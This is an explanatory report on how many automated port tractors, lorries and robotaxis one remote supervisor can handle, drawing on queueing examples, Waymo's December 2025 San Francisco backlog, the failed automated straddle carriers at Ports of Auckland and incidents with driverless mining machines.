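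The robots in these mazes never crashed, so people had more reason to trust them than they would have in a port. Even so, participants often stepped in before a robot was stuck, because they saw a dead end ahead or doubted it would cope. Neglect times measured without a person present were therefore too long. A port would make the same mistake if it calculated its ratio of vehicles to supervisors only from the tractors' logged requests and ignored how often supervisors check on vehicles that are working normally.

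In a later experiment, reported in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for the point at which extra robots stop helping. They gave 12 people teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots and eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get every robot out. People collected more objects as teams grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. But they also left more robots behind with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was between four and six.

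As the teams grew, people became worse at choosing which robot to help next, although they spent about as long on each one. Crandall and Cummings compared four published ways of predicting the best team size, including one that added waiting time to the fan-out formula, but none predicted it consistently. A terminal can use the formula to compare two designs, but it has to find its limit by trial. It should count mistakes as well as containers moved, because in the maze, counting only the objects made six robots look like an improvement.

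### A queue with one supervisor

A fan-out of 11 assumes that requests never overlap. In practice, two tractors sometimes need help at once, and one has to wait. Queueing theory provides a way to estimate the wait. The following example uses illustrative figures, not measurements from a port.

Each vehicle asks for help three times per running hour, and each request takes two minutes on average. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

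- One supervisor handles requests in order of arrival, and does nothing else.
- Requests are random and independent, so one vehicle's trouble does not make another's more likely.
- A stopped vehicle makes no new requests.
- The length of each request varies randomly around two minutes, including the time to understand the scene, and does not grow with the fleet.

Let r be the request rate per minute multiplied by the average help time, which is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. With N vehicles, the share of time in which nobody needs help is

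P₀ = 1 ÷ Σ [N! ÷ (N − n)!] × rⁿ, added up from n = 0 to n = N

For four vehicles, the sum is 1 + 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.024 + 0.0024 = 1.5464, so P₀ is 0.647. The supervisor is busy for the other 35% of the time and completes 0.177 requests a minute. To generate that many requests, an average of 3.53 vehicles must be running, which leaves 0.47 stopped. Dividing 0.47 by 0.177 gives an average stop of 2.64 minutes, made up of 0.64 minutes of waiting and 2 minutes of help.

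| Vehicles | Average wait for help | Average number running | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 min | 3.5 | 35% |
| 6 | 1.3 min | 5.2 | 52% |
| 8 | 2.2 min | 6.6 | 66% |
| 11 | 4.3 min | 8.4 | 84% |

When one person supervises eight vehicles instead of four, the average wait for help more than triples. With 11 vehicles, the number the fan-out formula gave, a tractor waits on average twice as long for help as the help takes. These averages include requests that the supervisor answers immediately. About 27% of requests have to wait with four vehicles, compared with 59% with eight.

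If all eight vehicles stop together and each needs exactly two minutes of the supervisor's time, the last one waits 14 minutes. This almost never happens in the random model, which assumes that the vehicles' problems are unrelated.

More reliable vehicles shorten the average wait for help, but not the waits after a stop that affects the whole fleet. If each tractor needed help only once every two running hours, the average wait with eight vehicles would fall from 2.2 minutes to about 15 seconds. One person could then serve 20 tractors with an average wait of under a minute. After a fleet-wide stop, however, the last of the 20 would wait 38 minutes. As tractors become more reliable, a terminal that staffs for the average day will tend to assign more of them to each supervisor, which will lengthen the waits after a fleet-wide stop.

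Ordinary requests are answered sooner when supervisors share vehicles. If two supervisors each have their own four tractors, a tractor that needs help waits an average of 38 seconds. If they share all eight, the ratio is still 1:4, but the average wait falls to about 11 seconds because a tractor waits only when both supervisors are busy. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied people who supervised robots together, using an experiment and a simulation, and found signs that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, so a control room whose supervisors look idle for half the shift is not necessarily overstaffed.

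### Remote drivers shared among lorries

A supervisor could plausibly approve a path in two minutes, but driving a vehicle remotely for a whole trip takes much longer. The number of vehicles one person can handle then depends on how often each vehicle stands still. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), Madadi, Nadi and colleagues simulated this case for road freight in the Dutch province of South Holland. Their lorries cannot drive themselves. A remote driver takes a lorry to its next stop, then switches to another while the first is loading or unloading.

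An existing freight model, which its developers had calibrated with lorry trip records, supplied about 124,000 tours for an average day. Madadi and colleagues randomly selected 1% of them, or 1,244 tours with 5,326 trips. A lorry ready to leave queued if no remote driver was free. The researchers varied the number of remote drivers per lorry from 0.3 to 1, the takeover time from zero to three minutes, the starting hour and the length of the working day. Remote drivers had to rest for 45 minutes after four and a half hours, or could take ten-minute breaks between trips. The researchers ran each of the 360 resulting scenarios five times.

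| Remote drivers per lorry | Working day | Average wait | Extra time to finish all tours | Labour saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 hours | Almost none | Almost none | 40% |
| 0.5 | 9 hours | 4 to 10 min | 5 to 10% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 9 hours | 85 min | 86% | Not given |
| About 0.3 | 24 hours | 4 to 12 min | 4% | 67% |

At a ratio of 0.6 remote drivers per lorry, one person serves about 1.7 lorries. The bottom two rows have nearly the same ratio but very different results. In the nine-hour case, which also used the longest takeover time, many lorries were due to leave during the morning peak. In the 24-hour case, departures were more spread out, so 250 remote drivers could serve 800 lorries.

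Madadi and colleagues count only labour savings and assume that drivers and remote drivers earn the same wage. They leave out the cost of idle lorries and unreliable deliveries, so the savings at 0.5 and 0.3 are too high. They also leave out everything a driver does besides driving.

These ratios are relevant mainly to a terminal that starts with remote driving, as Muuga did. They are not a forecast for self-driving port tractors, which need a remote driver only occasionally. Remotely driven port tractors also stand still regularly, under quay cranes and in the yard, so their drivers could switch between them. But when a ship is in, the terminal needs nearly all its tractors moving, much as in the simulated morning peak. It would have to staff for that period or accept queues when delays cost the most.

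### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Call centres estimate staffing from the average number and length of calls, and some researchers have applied the same method to driverless cars. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate for a United States in which automated systems do all the driving. If each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. But an emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once would give each operator nearly eight to handle, even if all of them were at work.

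Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has come closest to testing in practice how many vehicles one person can supervise. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, although some of the 3,000 will have been parked or charging. The assistants respond to specific requests from a car's driving system rather than watching the cars, and the system can reject their advice.

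On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller.

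Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed around noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car eventually continued by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the trouble at failed signals.

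The delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), made also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments, records 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent over two and a half hours on these calls in total, mostly on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

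Waymo's and the city's accounts agree on the main cause, but Waymo's leaves out how long the trouble lasted. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service reduced new demand but did not move the cars already in the road. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and says its staff were too busy to record everything.

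At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for its slow responses to both cars and hotline calls, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. The surge cannot fully explain the hotline delays, because on 8 June 2025, months before the power cut, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the peak ratio for that evening, because the company has not published how many requests arrived or how many assistants were available to answer them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies replied to an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey, and none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene. Without that frequency, a staffing ratio is a poor guide to how hard the staff work or how long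 a vehicle waits.

Waymo's fixes mostly reduce the number of questions its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, so the cars need fewer confirmations to handle dark traffic signals there. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Similarly, if a flooded lane or a new road marking stops ten tractors in a port, a supervisor could examine it once and send the answer to all of them. A wrong answer would also reach all ten, so a second person should check it.

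A single event, such as a downpour, a faulty map update or a network failure, can also make many port vehicles request help at once. Unlike a robotaxi company, a terminal controls the work, so it can pause a quay crane and stop sending tractors into the affected area within minutes, before the queue of requests grows. This only works if someone has the authority to pause a ship's unloading and knows how long a queue should trigger the pause.

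Some stopped vehicles need help from someone on site as well as from a remote supervisor. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) finds that in many incidents with failed driverless cars, emergency workers had to contact remote assistance or disable the car's self-driving system. In a port, this work falls to yard attendants and mechanics. If a terminal has one supervisor for every eight tractors but only one attendant for every 40, the number of attendants may limit how many tractors it can run.

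### Watching for what the vehicles miss

The queue does not include dangers that no vehicle reports. If the supervisor is supposed to notice those, attention limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. Suppose a person looks at each of eight video feeds for five seconds in turn. Each tractor then goes unwatched for 35 seconds at a time, during which it travels about 240 metres at 25 km/h. With four feeds, it still travels about 100 metres. In practice, a supervisor cannot continuously watch more than one vehicle, and may react too late even when watching only one.

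People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. After three hours without a problem, a supervisor is more likely to miss one than at the start of the shift. Adding vehicles may make the job less monotonous, since more happens, but each vehicle then gets less attention.

Changing the display can help to some extent. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared ways of alerting people who monitored ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Signals that people could feel, alone or combined with visual ones, gave them better awareness than visual signals alone, without increasing their workload. Workload rose with the demands of the situation, whichever display people used. A vibrating wristband might therefore draw a port supervisor's attention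 to the right tractor sooner, but it would not help with an object the tractor failed to detect, because nothing would trigger the signal.

Helping one vehicle takes attention from the rest. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) studied remote operators handling automated cars at roadworks and measured their performance when several requests arrived at once. The interface included a second display that showed the front camera view of another chosen vehicle. The study takes up Hashimoto and colleagues' earlier question of how many extra operators a group of N vehicles needs while one is under manual control. The answer could be anything up to N − 1, depending on whether the other vehicles need watching.

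Published ratios of supervisors to vehicles range from 1:1 for the airport shuttles in Tallinn to about 1:43 at Waymo, mainly because the two operators give their supervisors different jobs. Neither has found a general human limit. No published experiment seems to have followed port supervisors through full shifts at 1:4 and 1:8 and counted the hazards they missed, so a terminal that relies on people to catch hazards has little basis for choosing between those ratios.

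### What a higher ratio saves, and what happens to skill

The economic case for automation depends heavily on the first few vehicles each person supervises. A terminal with 24 tractors needs 24 drivers at a time. With one supervisor for every four tractors (1:4), it needs six supervisors, at 1:6 four and at 1:8 three. Moving to 1:4 removes 18 posts, and going from 1:4 to 1:8 removes only three more. Fernride's chief executive told FreightWaves that there is already a business case at 1:4, but he gave no costs. The terminal also has to pay an annual subscription for the system.

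Cutting those last three posts leaves more tractors idle. With the request rates in the queue example, six separate groups of four keep an average of 21.2 tractors running, while three groups of eight keep 19.9. The terminal saves three supervisors but loses the work of about 1.3 tractors. Whether this saves money overall depends on wages, the cost of a tractor and whether the quay cranes have to wait. If the tractors need help less often, the loss shrinks and the case for the higher ratio is stronger.

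For 100 tractors, moving from four per supervisor to eight cuts the number of posts from 25 to 13. If the port works around the clock, the 12 posts saved amount to at least 50 jobs. An operator with a large fleet has a strong incentive to assign more vehicles to each supervisor, but it also has the most vehicles that could stop at once. It could use part of the saving to keep people on call, such as planners or trainers who can answer requests within a few minutes.

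Critics of high ratios object that supervisors will lose their skills as interventions become rarer. In the queue example, a person with eight tractors handles about 20 requests an hour and gets ample practice. If the tractors improve until each sends a request only once every ten running hours, the same person gets about six requests in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 20 requires remote driving, the supervisor drives about once every three shifts, probably in a situation too difficult for the automation.

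The objection that supervisors will get out of practice is sound, but it applies to better automation, not to supervising more vehicles. If each tractor requests help equally often, a supervisor with eight tractors gets about twice as much practice as one with four. If a terminal keeps the number of tractors per supervisor low while the tractors improve, its supervisors will be both bored and out of practice.

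Terminals can schedule the missing practice. Supervisors could drive tractors remotely on a closed route each week, or use a simulator to work through recorded incidents, including a stop of the whole fleet. Alternatively, a few people could do all the remote driving so that they stay skilled, while the others only approve paths and restarts. Tractors could then have to wait for a specialist when two needed driving at once, and every shift would need a specialist on duty. Drills also add to staffing needs, by about 5% if each supervisor spends two hours of a 40-hour week on them.

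## The automated straddle carriers at Ports of Auckland

The automation project at Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, is one of the best-documented failures of driverless vehicles in a port. From June 2020, the company, which is owned by the city council, ran automated straddle carriers in part of its Fergusson container terminal. Software faults caused two of them to crash into containers. The automated carriers injured nobody, but the company abandoned the project in 2022. In 2018, a driver died when his straddle carrier overturned at the same terminal. At the time, the port was regularly receiving reports of carriers close to tipping.

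### A terminal in two parts

Auckland's port lies in the city centre and has little room to grow. In June 2015 it lost a court case over a wharf extension, and two months later it began consulting on automation, according to *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), a report commissioned by the International Transport Workers' Federation. The new carriers would stack containers four high instead of three. Managers expected to raise capacity from 900,000 twenty-foot units a year to at least 1.6 million and to cut up to 50 jobs. In 2016 they decided to go ahead, aiming to finish in late 2019 or early 2020, according to *Ports of Auckland Ends Automation Project* (Wade, 2022).

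Few terminals have automated while still handling ships, which the chief executive of Ports of Auckland, Tony Gibson, compared to "having heart surgery while you're playing tennis". Terex Port Solutions, now part of Konecranes, supplied 27 automated carriers, which the NZ Herald reports have no driver's cab. PortNews' *Milestone Konecranes automation project goes live at Ports of Auckland* (2020) puts the manual fleet at 24. The port planned to keep human drivers beneath the quay cranes, where the work is more complex, while the driverless carriers moved containers in the yard and loaded trucks. It also divided the yard, giving about a third of the terminal to the automated carriers.

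Matt Ball, the port's spokesman, described the safety layers in *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*, a report by the public broadcaster RNZ. One control system drove the carriers along their routes, and a geofence was meant to stop them from leaving the automated area. Ball said the geofence ran on a different system, which the port had tested more thoroughly than the one that drove the carriers. Remote staff had operating desks, but the port didn't say in its statements how many people worked there or what they had to watch for.

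The first phase went live in June 2020. By September, the mixed fleet had served 26 ships. Haworth and Smith report that the port never fully used all 27 automated carriers and tested no more than six at a time.

### Over the wall in November 2020

In early November 2020, the port took the automated carriers out of service for an urgent software fix. Later that month, one of them should have turned left but went straight on because, in Ball's words, "the system became overloaded". The carrier, which weighed about 70 tonnes, crossed a low retaining wall, hit a container and stopped. It probably stayed upright, since Ball mentions no overturning. Haworth and Smith write in their timeline that it fell over, but in their main text they write that it toppled over the barrier and then hit the container.

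Ball said the systems "kicked in and stopped it" once it had hit the container. The impact may have triggered a protective stop, or the container itself may have largely stopped the carrier. Either way, no safety layer stopped the carrier when it missed the turn. The incident did not test the geofence, because by the port's account the carrier never left the automated area, so the port's confidence in the geofence still rested on its earlier trials.

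Ball did not explain what "overloaded" meant. If the control computer had more work than it could finish in time, a separate check could have halted the carrier when a steering command came late or the carrier strayed too far from its planned path. Either the carrier had no such check or the check failed. The geofence may not have been fully independent of the control computer. Both needed the carrier's position and its brakes, and if they took the position from the same equipment, one wrong reading could have caused errors in both.

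A remote supervisor could have done little once the carrier missed its turn. The port has not published the carrier's speed, but even at 10 km/h it would have travelled about 6 metres before starting to brake, given the 2.2 seconds that the earlier example allowed for a remote stop to take effect. The supervisor would also have needed to know that this carrier was supposed to turn left. Earlier, if the overload built up gradually and the control room had a display of it, someone might have been able to take a few carriers out of service before the system fell behind.

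The port halted all 27 carriers and notified WorkSafe, the national workplace safety regulator, which looked into the collision. Within days the port had updated the software and started testing it, and was about to decide on a restart. Ball said nobody had been in danger and that such an event was more or less to be expected while the port was testing and improving the system. He said the halt slowed service to trucks a little but sped up work on the ships, because the port could rearrange its staff. WorkSafe does not seem to have published any findings.

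### No robust safety case

The only account of the next recorded incident comes from the dockworkers' union. In February 2021 the Maritime Union of New Zealand (2021) described a photograph of a stack that had tipped over and jammed beneath an automated carrier's spreader, the frame that grips the container. The union blamed the yard's stacking program for putting 40-foot containers on top of 20-foot ones. That is plausible, but a photograph cannot show whether the program, the data or an operator's instruction was wrong.

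The project's most important safety finding came a month later, in a review by CHASNZ, a construction safety charity. The council had ordered the review after a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a worker lashing containers aboard a ship, in August 2020. No automated vehicle was involved. In 2024 a court convicted Gibson of a safety offence over the death, according to Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025). His appeal has since reached the High Court.

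CHASNZ's *POAL independent health and safety review* (2021) praised the project team's innovative approach and found that safety was clearly a priority for the team. But it also found that the team could not make a robust safety case, an evidence-based argument that the whole system was safe enough to develop and operate. The team could point to individual safeguards but had no framework for showing that these covered the hazards of putting driverless machines into a working manual terminal.

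The port's board was poorly placed to notice the gap, because the reports it had commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG were limited in scope and not technical. An outside specialist had started a "bow tie" analysis, which maps the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other, with the safeguards in between, but it was unfinished and fairly general. CHASNZ wanted competent safety engineers to build the missing framework, and marked this for immediate action. It also wanted human factors specialists to examine control-room work across the port.

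CHASNZ was not investigating the November collision or working to a court's standard of evidence. It found that the port could not show the carriers were safe, but it did not find that they were dangerous. The carriers were still operating three months later.

### The collision of June 2021

At about 3 am on 17 June 2021, a software fault led an automated carrier to hit a stacked container with the one it was carrying, according to Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations*. RNZ's *Auckland port's controversial automation system paused after another crash* (2021) reports that the carrier lost control. The port did not say what stopped the carrier. It credited the geofence with keeping people safe, although the geofence could not protect the container stacks inside it.

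A supervisor probably could not have prevented this collision. Carriers routinely work close to the stacks, so the move may have looked normal until shortly before the impact. Afterwards, the supervisor could have stopped the carrier, kept mechanics away from the damaged stack and, probably most usefully, halted the other carriers.

The port said that nobody had been at risk at any stage. People were outside the geofenced area that night, and the carrier had not crossed its boundary. The port also said that there could be a risk if the same thing happened again, and it suspended automated operations. Another time, a mechanic might be inside the area, or a carrier might knock a container off a stack at the edge and send it over the boundary.

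Until the port knew the cause, it also could not be sure whether other carriers had the same fault. If they ran the same software, any of them might do what this one had done. A loaded carrier weighs more than 100 tonnes, according to the ITF's statement in Scoop's *Common Sense And International Solidarity Prevail*. The port called a dangerous repeat "a very small possibility" but was not prepared to continue until it had investigated the risk and added any controls it needed. It did not propose to keep the carriers running under closer supervision, which was sensible because a supervisor could have done little in either collision.

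The port expanded manual work and kept a smaller automated area for testing. The Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Automation project at Ports of Auckland requires intervention* (2021) agreed with the suspension and urged the port to scale the project back or abandon it. As with the first collision, WorkSafe does not appear to have published a finding.

### Cancellation, costs and the Binns review

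The port planned a return in four stages, with full operation in late March 2022 at the earliest. It began the second stage, a larger test area with more kinds of task, in mid-January. In June a largely new board cancelled the project. Autofile's *Port shelves automation plan* (2022) quotes the chair, Jan Dawson, as saying the board had taken advice from independent experts and considered the work still required. The board cited continuing delays, disappointing performance and a lack of confidence in the timetable and the final cost. The new chief executive, Roger Gray, said the software had not been stable enough and could not run at the speed the port needed. In two years, the automated carriers had served 120 ships.

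Estimates of the cost vary widely because they measure different things. Haworth and Smith collect these:

| Cost | NZ$ | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Investments written off, mainly software and guidance system | 65 million | The port |
| Whole project | 330 to 400 million | Press and industry estimates |
| Congestion charges by shipping lines | About 150 million | Freight forwarders' federation and Hazledine |
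| Dividends the council did not receive | About 160 million | Comparison with earlier years |
| Delays to imports | 1 billion | Hazledine, an economist, for the ITF report |

The write-off is the most reliable figure, but it excludes equipment the port could still use and the business it lost. The upper estimate for the whole project looks high, since the port's total capital spending in the three main years was NZ$382 million, which included other purchases.

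The billion-dollar estimate is weaker still. Hazledine assumed that each tonne of imports lost NZ$1 of value per hour of delay, and that the average delay was five days. Using the report's figure of 3.4 million tonnes a year, 18 months of such delays would cost about NZ$610 million rather than a billion. The calculation also attributes all the delay to automation, although the port was short of staff and the pandemic had disrupted shipping. Haworth and Smith fairly reply that other New Zealand ports went through the same pandemic without the same congestion.

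The automation project partly caused the staff shortage. Gray said the port had expected automation to take over the work of people who left, so it had stopped replacing them. By November 2020 the port was 50 to 80 workers short, while the machines were still being debugged and drivers were handling most of the containers.

At the mayor's request, the board appointed Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, to review how the port had governed the project. According to the NZ Herald, Binns found the business case unsatisfactory and the vendor selection poorly structured. The chosen vendor had advised the port since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the system it then sold. The contract did not adequately guarantee the software's performance, and the port carried the risk of integrating the software with its own systems. The project team worked in isolation with too few experienced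 people from the business, and managers did not pass their concerns up to the board. Binns held the board responsible for the decisions and for monitoring the vendors.

Haworth and Smith also quote Binns's finding that someone changed vital criteria in the acceptance tests, which made them easier to pass, though Binns could not establish why. There can be good reasons to change a test, for example if it measures the wrong thing, but unless someone records the reason, a later supervisor cannot tell whether a carrier that passed is any safer than one that would have failed the original test.

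Binns examined governance and CHASNZ examined safety management, so neither set out to explain why the software failed. The public knows far more about how the port bought the system than about its technical faults.

### The port's account and the unions'

The port and the unions agree that software faults caused the two collisions, that nobody was hurt and that the June suspension was right. They disagree about how close the carriers came to hurting someone and about why the project failed.

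The port cited the geofence to argue that the carriers were safe, while the unions cited people who had worked near them. Grant Williams, a stevedore who worked on the automated carriers, told Haworth and Smith's team of "unprogrammed movements" and thought the testing was too weak to give any assurance. Drivers of manual carriers said they were afraid to work near the driverless ones. The mayor, Phil Goff, whose council owned the port, also called the carriers' behaviour life-threatening. No log of the movements accompanies any of these statements, so they cannot establish how often the carriers moved unexpectedly or how close they came to people. The port has published no test results for the geofence. CHASNZ is the most independent source on safety, and its finding weakens the port's reassurance but does not prove the unions' case.

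The Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Automation report confirms total debacle with failed Ports of Auckland project* (2022) argues that the union had repeatedly warned the port. Gibson and the former chair, Liz Coutts, rejected Binns's conclusions and blamed the failure on the pandemic and the attitude of workers. Dawson accepted the recommendations but told DCN that the former leadership had undertaken the project for the right reasons. The union's members stood to lose jobs, and the former managers had staked their reputations on the carriers. Binns took neither side on automation itself, but he agreed with the union that the port had made too little use of people who knew the work.

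The unions are less convincing when they link the project to deaths at the port. Haworth and Smith accept that automated machinery did not directly cause any of them, but suggest that managers pushed drivers to work faster because the automated carriers were underperforming. This could help explain the rise in injuries after 2020, but it cannot explain the overturning of August 2018, which happened almost two years before the automated carriers went live. Construction for the project had already reduced the terminal's capacity by then, which may have added pressure, but the bonus scheme that the court criticised dated from a labour dispute in 2012.

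### The tip alarms of 2018

Laboom Dyer, aged 23, was driving a manual carrier on a 12-hour night shift on 27 August 2018. RNZ's *Port fatality the risk of harm was significant judge* reports that at about 3.45 am he attempted a U-turn at 25 km/h after passing the turning point for his next container. The carrier, which was about 13 metres high, tipped over. Dyer, who was not wearing a seatbelt, later died in hospital.

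The port's carriers had an alarm that sounded when a driver took a corner too fast. The port was receiving reports that these alarms went off regularly, but it did not act on them, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality*. Dyer had one of the highest alarm rates in the company, yet regularly received bonuses for fast work, RNZ (2020) reports. According to the NZ Herald, the port had once run a training programme that reduced the alarms, but it ended the programme, and the alarms were back at their earlier level by the night of the accident.

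The port pleaded guilty. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Ports of Auckland Limited*, Judge Thomas (2020) fined it NZ$540,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$136,000 in reparation. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Court Summary* lists steps the port could reasonably have taken, including setting up an effective system for monitoring and addressing critical tip alarms, enforcing seatbelt rules, and rewarding stable driving through a bonus scheme.

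Dyer was driving at the port's maximum speed, so a speed check would have found nothing wrong. The sideways force in a turn grows with the square of the speed, and slowing from 25 to 18 km/h would have roughly halved it. The tip alarm was a much better indicator of danger than the speed limit, but it alerts a driver who is already in the turn, when it may be too late. The alarm records were more valuable, because managers could have used them to decide which drivers to speak to and which turns to redesign, and to see whether the bonus encouraged risky driving.

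There was a similar weakness with the automated carriers, as the port reacted quickly to both collisions but slowly to the problems that preceded them. The evidence here is thinner because much of it comes from workers' recollections. Workers had reported odd movements, someone had made the acceptance tests easier, and from March 2021 the board had a written finding that the safety case was inadequate. Both yards lacked an effective rule for how many warnings were too many, who had to respond and who could stop the machines, which more screens or supervisors would not have fixed.

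Warnings from manned and automated carriers call for different responses. A tip alarm may reflect one driver's habits, so talking to that driver is a reasonable first step unless alarms are common across the fleet. An unexplained movement by an automated carrier may come from software that all the others share. A supervisor who sees one should therefore have the authority to stop the whole group, even if the carrier rights itself and nothing is damaged. Pressure to meet targets can discourage both responses. Drivers could earn a bonus, and Williams said the project's managers were pushing to meet the timeline.

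The port has since decided to convert its 27 automated carriers for human drivers, according to *Major development for our brother and sister longshoremen*, a notice from the ILA, the American dockworkers' union. These carriers can stack one container higher than the port's older ones, so they are likely to be taller and easier to tip. Their drivers will therefore depend on managers to read the alarm reports.

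## Which failures a supervisor can catch

Both automated carriers in Auckland hit containers before a remote supervisor could realistically have stepped in. Other failures take minutes to cause harm, and some start with a mistake in the control room. Ports have published little about any of these failures. The closest industrial evidence comes from Australian mines, where driverless haul trucks have shared roads with human drivers for more than ten years.

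### Hazards, faults and failures

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a loaded tractor moving where mechanics work. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition, such as a dirty lidar or a map with a lane in the wrong place. A failure happens when equipment stops doing its job, for example when the tractor does not detect a mechanic. A failure mode is the form a failure takes. A lidar may report nothing, report objects that aren't there or report real ones in the wrong place, and each needs a different defence.

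A fault can sit in software for months before it causes a failure. People can also get hurt when nothing has failed, because parts that each work as designed interact badly.

To catch a failure, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it and act in time. This is easy when a tractor stops and reports a flat tyre. If 30 tractors stop at once, anyone would notice, but it may take a while to work out whether the cause is the network, a software fault or a real danger. A tractor that reports the wrong position may look normal on the control room's map. When a tractor is about to hit someone, a supervisor cannot act in time, even if they see and understand what is happening.

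The time a supervisor has to catch a failure depends on how far away the harm is. Suppose the fleet software sends a tractor into a closed lane at 25 km/h. If the tractor takes about 25 metres to stop remotely, as in the earlier example, the supervisor has roughly 40 seconds to spot the mistake when the lane is 300 metres away, but less than a second when it is 30 metres away.

### What ports and mines have published

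There seems to be no published official investigation of an accident with a driverless vehicle in any port. The main source on the two collisions in Auckland is the port's own statements, and similar statements from other ports are hard to find in English, Chinese, Dutch or German. The lack of published reports is weak evidence that the vehicles are safe, because accident reports can stay in a regulator's files. Rijksoverheid's *Bijlage 1 bij besluit op Wob verzoek over ingediende meldingsformulieren* (2020), for example, contains accident forms that the Dutch government released after a freedom of information request. One form concerns Maasvlakte II, but the accident involved a crane and a container on a ship, not a driverless vehicle.

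Financial news gives even less detail. *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* (Strong, 2026) reports that automation delays and strikes reduced the port's throughput and forced HHLA to lower its 2026 earnings forecast, but it does not report whether a machine or its software failed.

Western Australia's mining regulator, by contrast, publishes short summaries of incidents. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, analysed 53 incidents that involved driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18, a vehicle with a driver entered the path the control system had assigned to a truck, and seven of these 18 ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. Some of the 53 incidents had nothing to do with automation, such as a lightning strike that blew up a tyre.

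The summaries show how these systems fail but not how often, because they don't give the distance the trucks drove. Mining companies report large improvements. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks, according to an analysis of its own records. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues accept that automation will probably make mining safer overall but also introduce new kinds of failure.

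Mines with driverless trucks resemble ports with mixed traffic in that central software assigns the routes, human drivers use some of the same roads, and a control room oversees the fleet. But haul trucks are far larger than terminal tractors, and their roads are unpaved. Drivers who enter a mine's autonomous zone also have a screen that shows the trucks' planned paths, while a haulier visiting Felixstowe relies on the LED panel on the driverless tractor.

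### People and objects the vehicle misses

A vehicle that misses a person or object because of a blocked sensor or a recognition error does not brake or raise an alarm. In October 2018 a driverless drilling rig in Western Australia ran into a parked light vehicle, a large object that is easy to detect. The mine took its other driverless machines out of service while it tested their hazard detection. The published summary does not give a cause for the collision.

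The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports a much fuller investigation. On 27 May 2019, a trainee and an instructor were supervising three driverless bulldozers from a trailer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. Each dozer pushed earth along its own strip, called a slot, then reversed and began again. An excavator with an operator on board was working behind the slots.

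A bank of earth should have separated the machines, but there was none behind slot 16. The dozers could not detect the excavator, and it was missing from the supervisors' map because its tracking unit had a damaged sensor. After lunch, the excavator operator and the supervisors discussed the afternoon's work but not the position of each dozer, and the operator believed that all three dozers had moved to the southern end.

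At about 1.40 pm, one dozer stopped working and the supervisor switched to it to look for the fault. Meanwhile another dozer reversed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. The dozer kept driving towards its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times, until its control system detected that its tracks were slipping, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy, and the dozer had stopped by the time he got through on another. He was unhurt.

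The supervisor had small camera views of the other dozers at the side of the screen, but nobody had reset the cameras that should have shown the whole area. The mine had considered collision-avoidance equipment before the accident but judged it not reasonably practicable.

The mine installed that equipment afterwards. A dozer now stops automatically if it comes within 20 metres of the excavator. Everyone who enters the zone carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres, and the area cameras have their own screen. The mine also no longer requires earth banks, which is more doubtful, because a bank still works when a tracking unit is broken, as one was that day. The new arrangement depends on staff confirming before each job that the electronics work.

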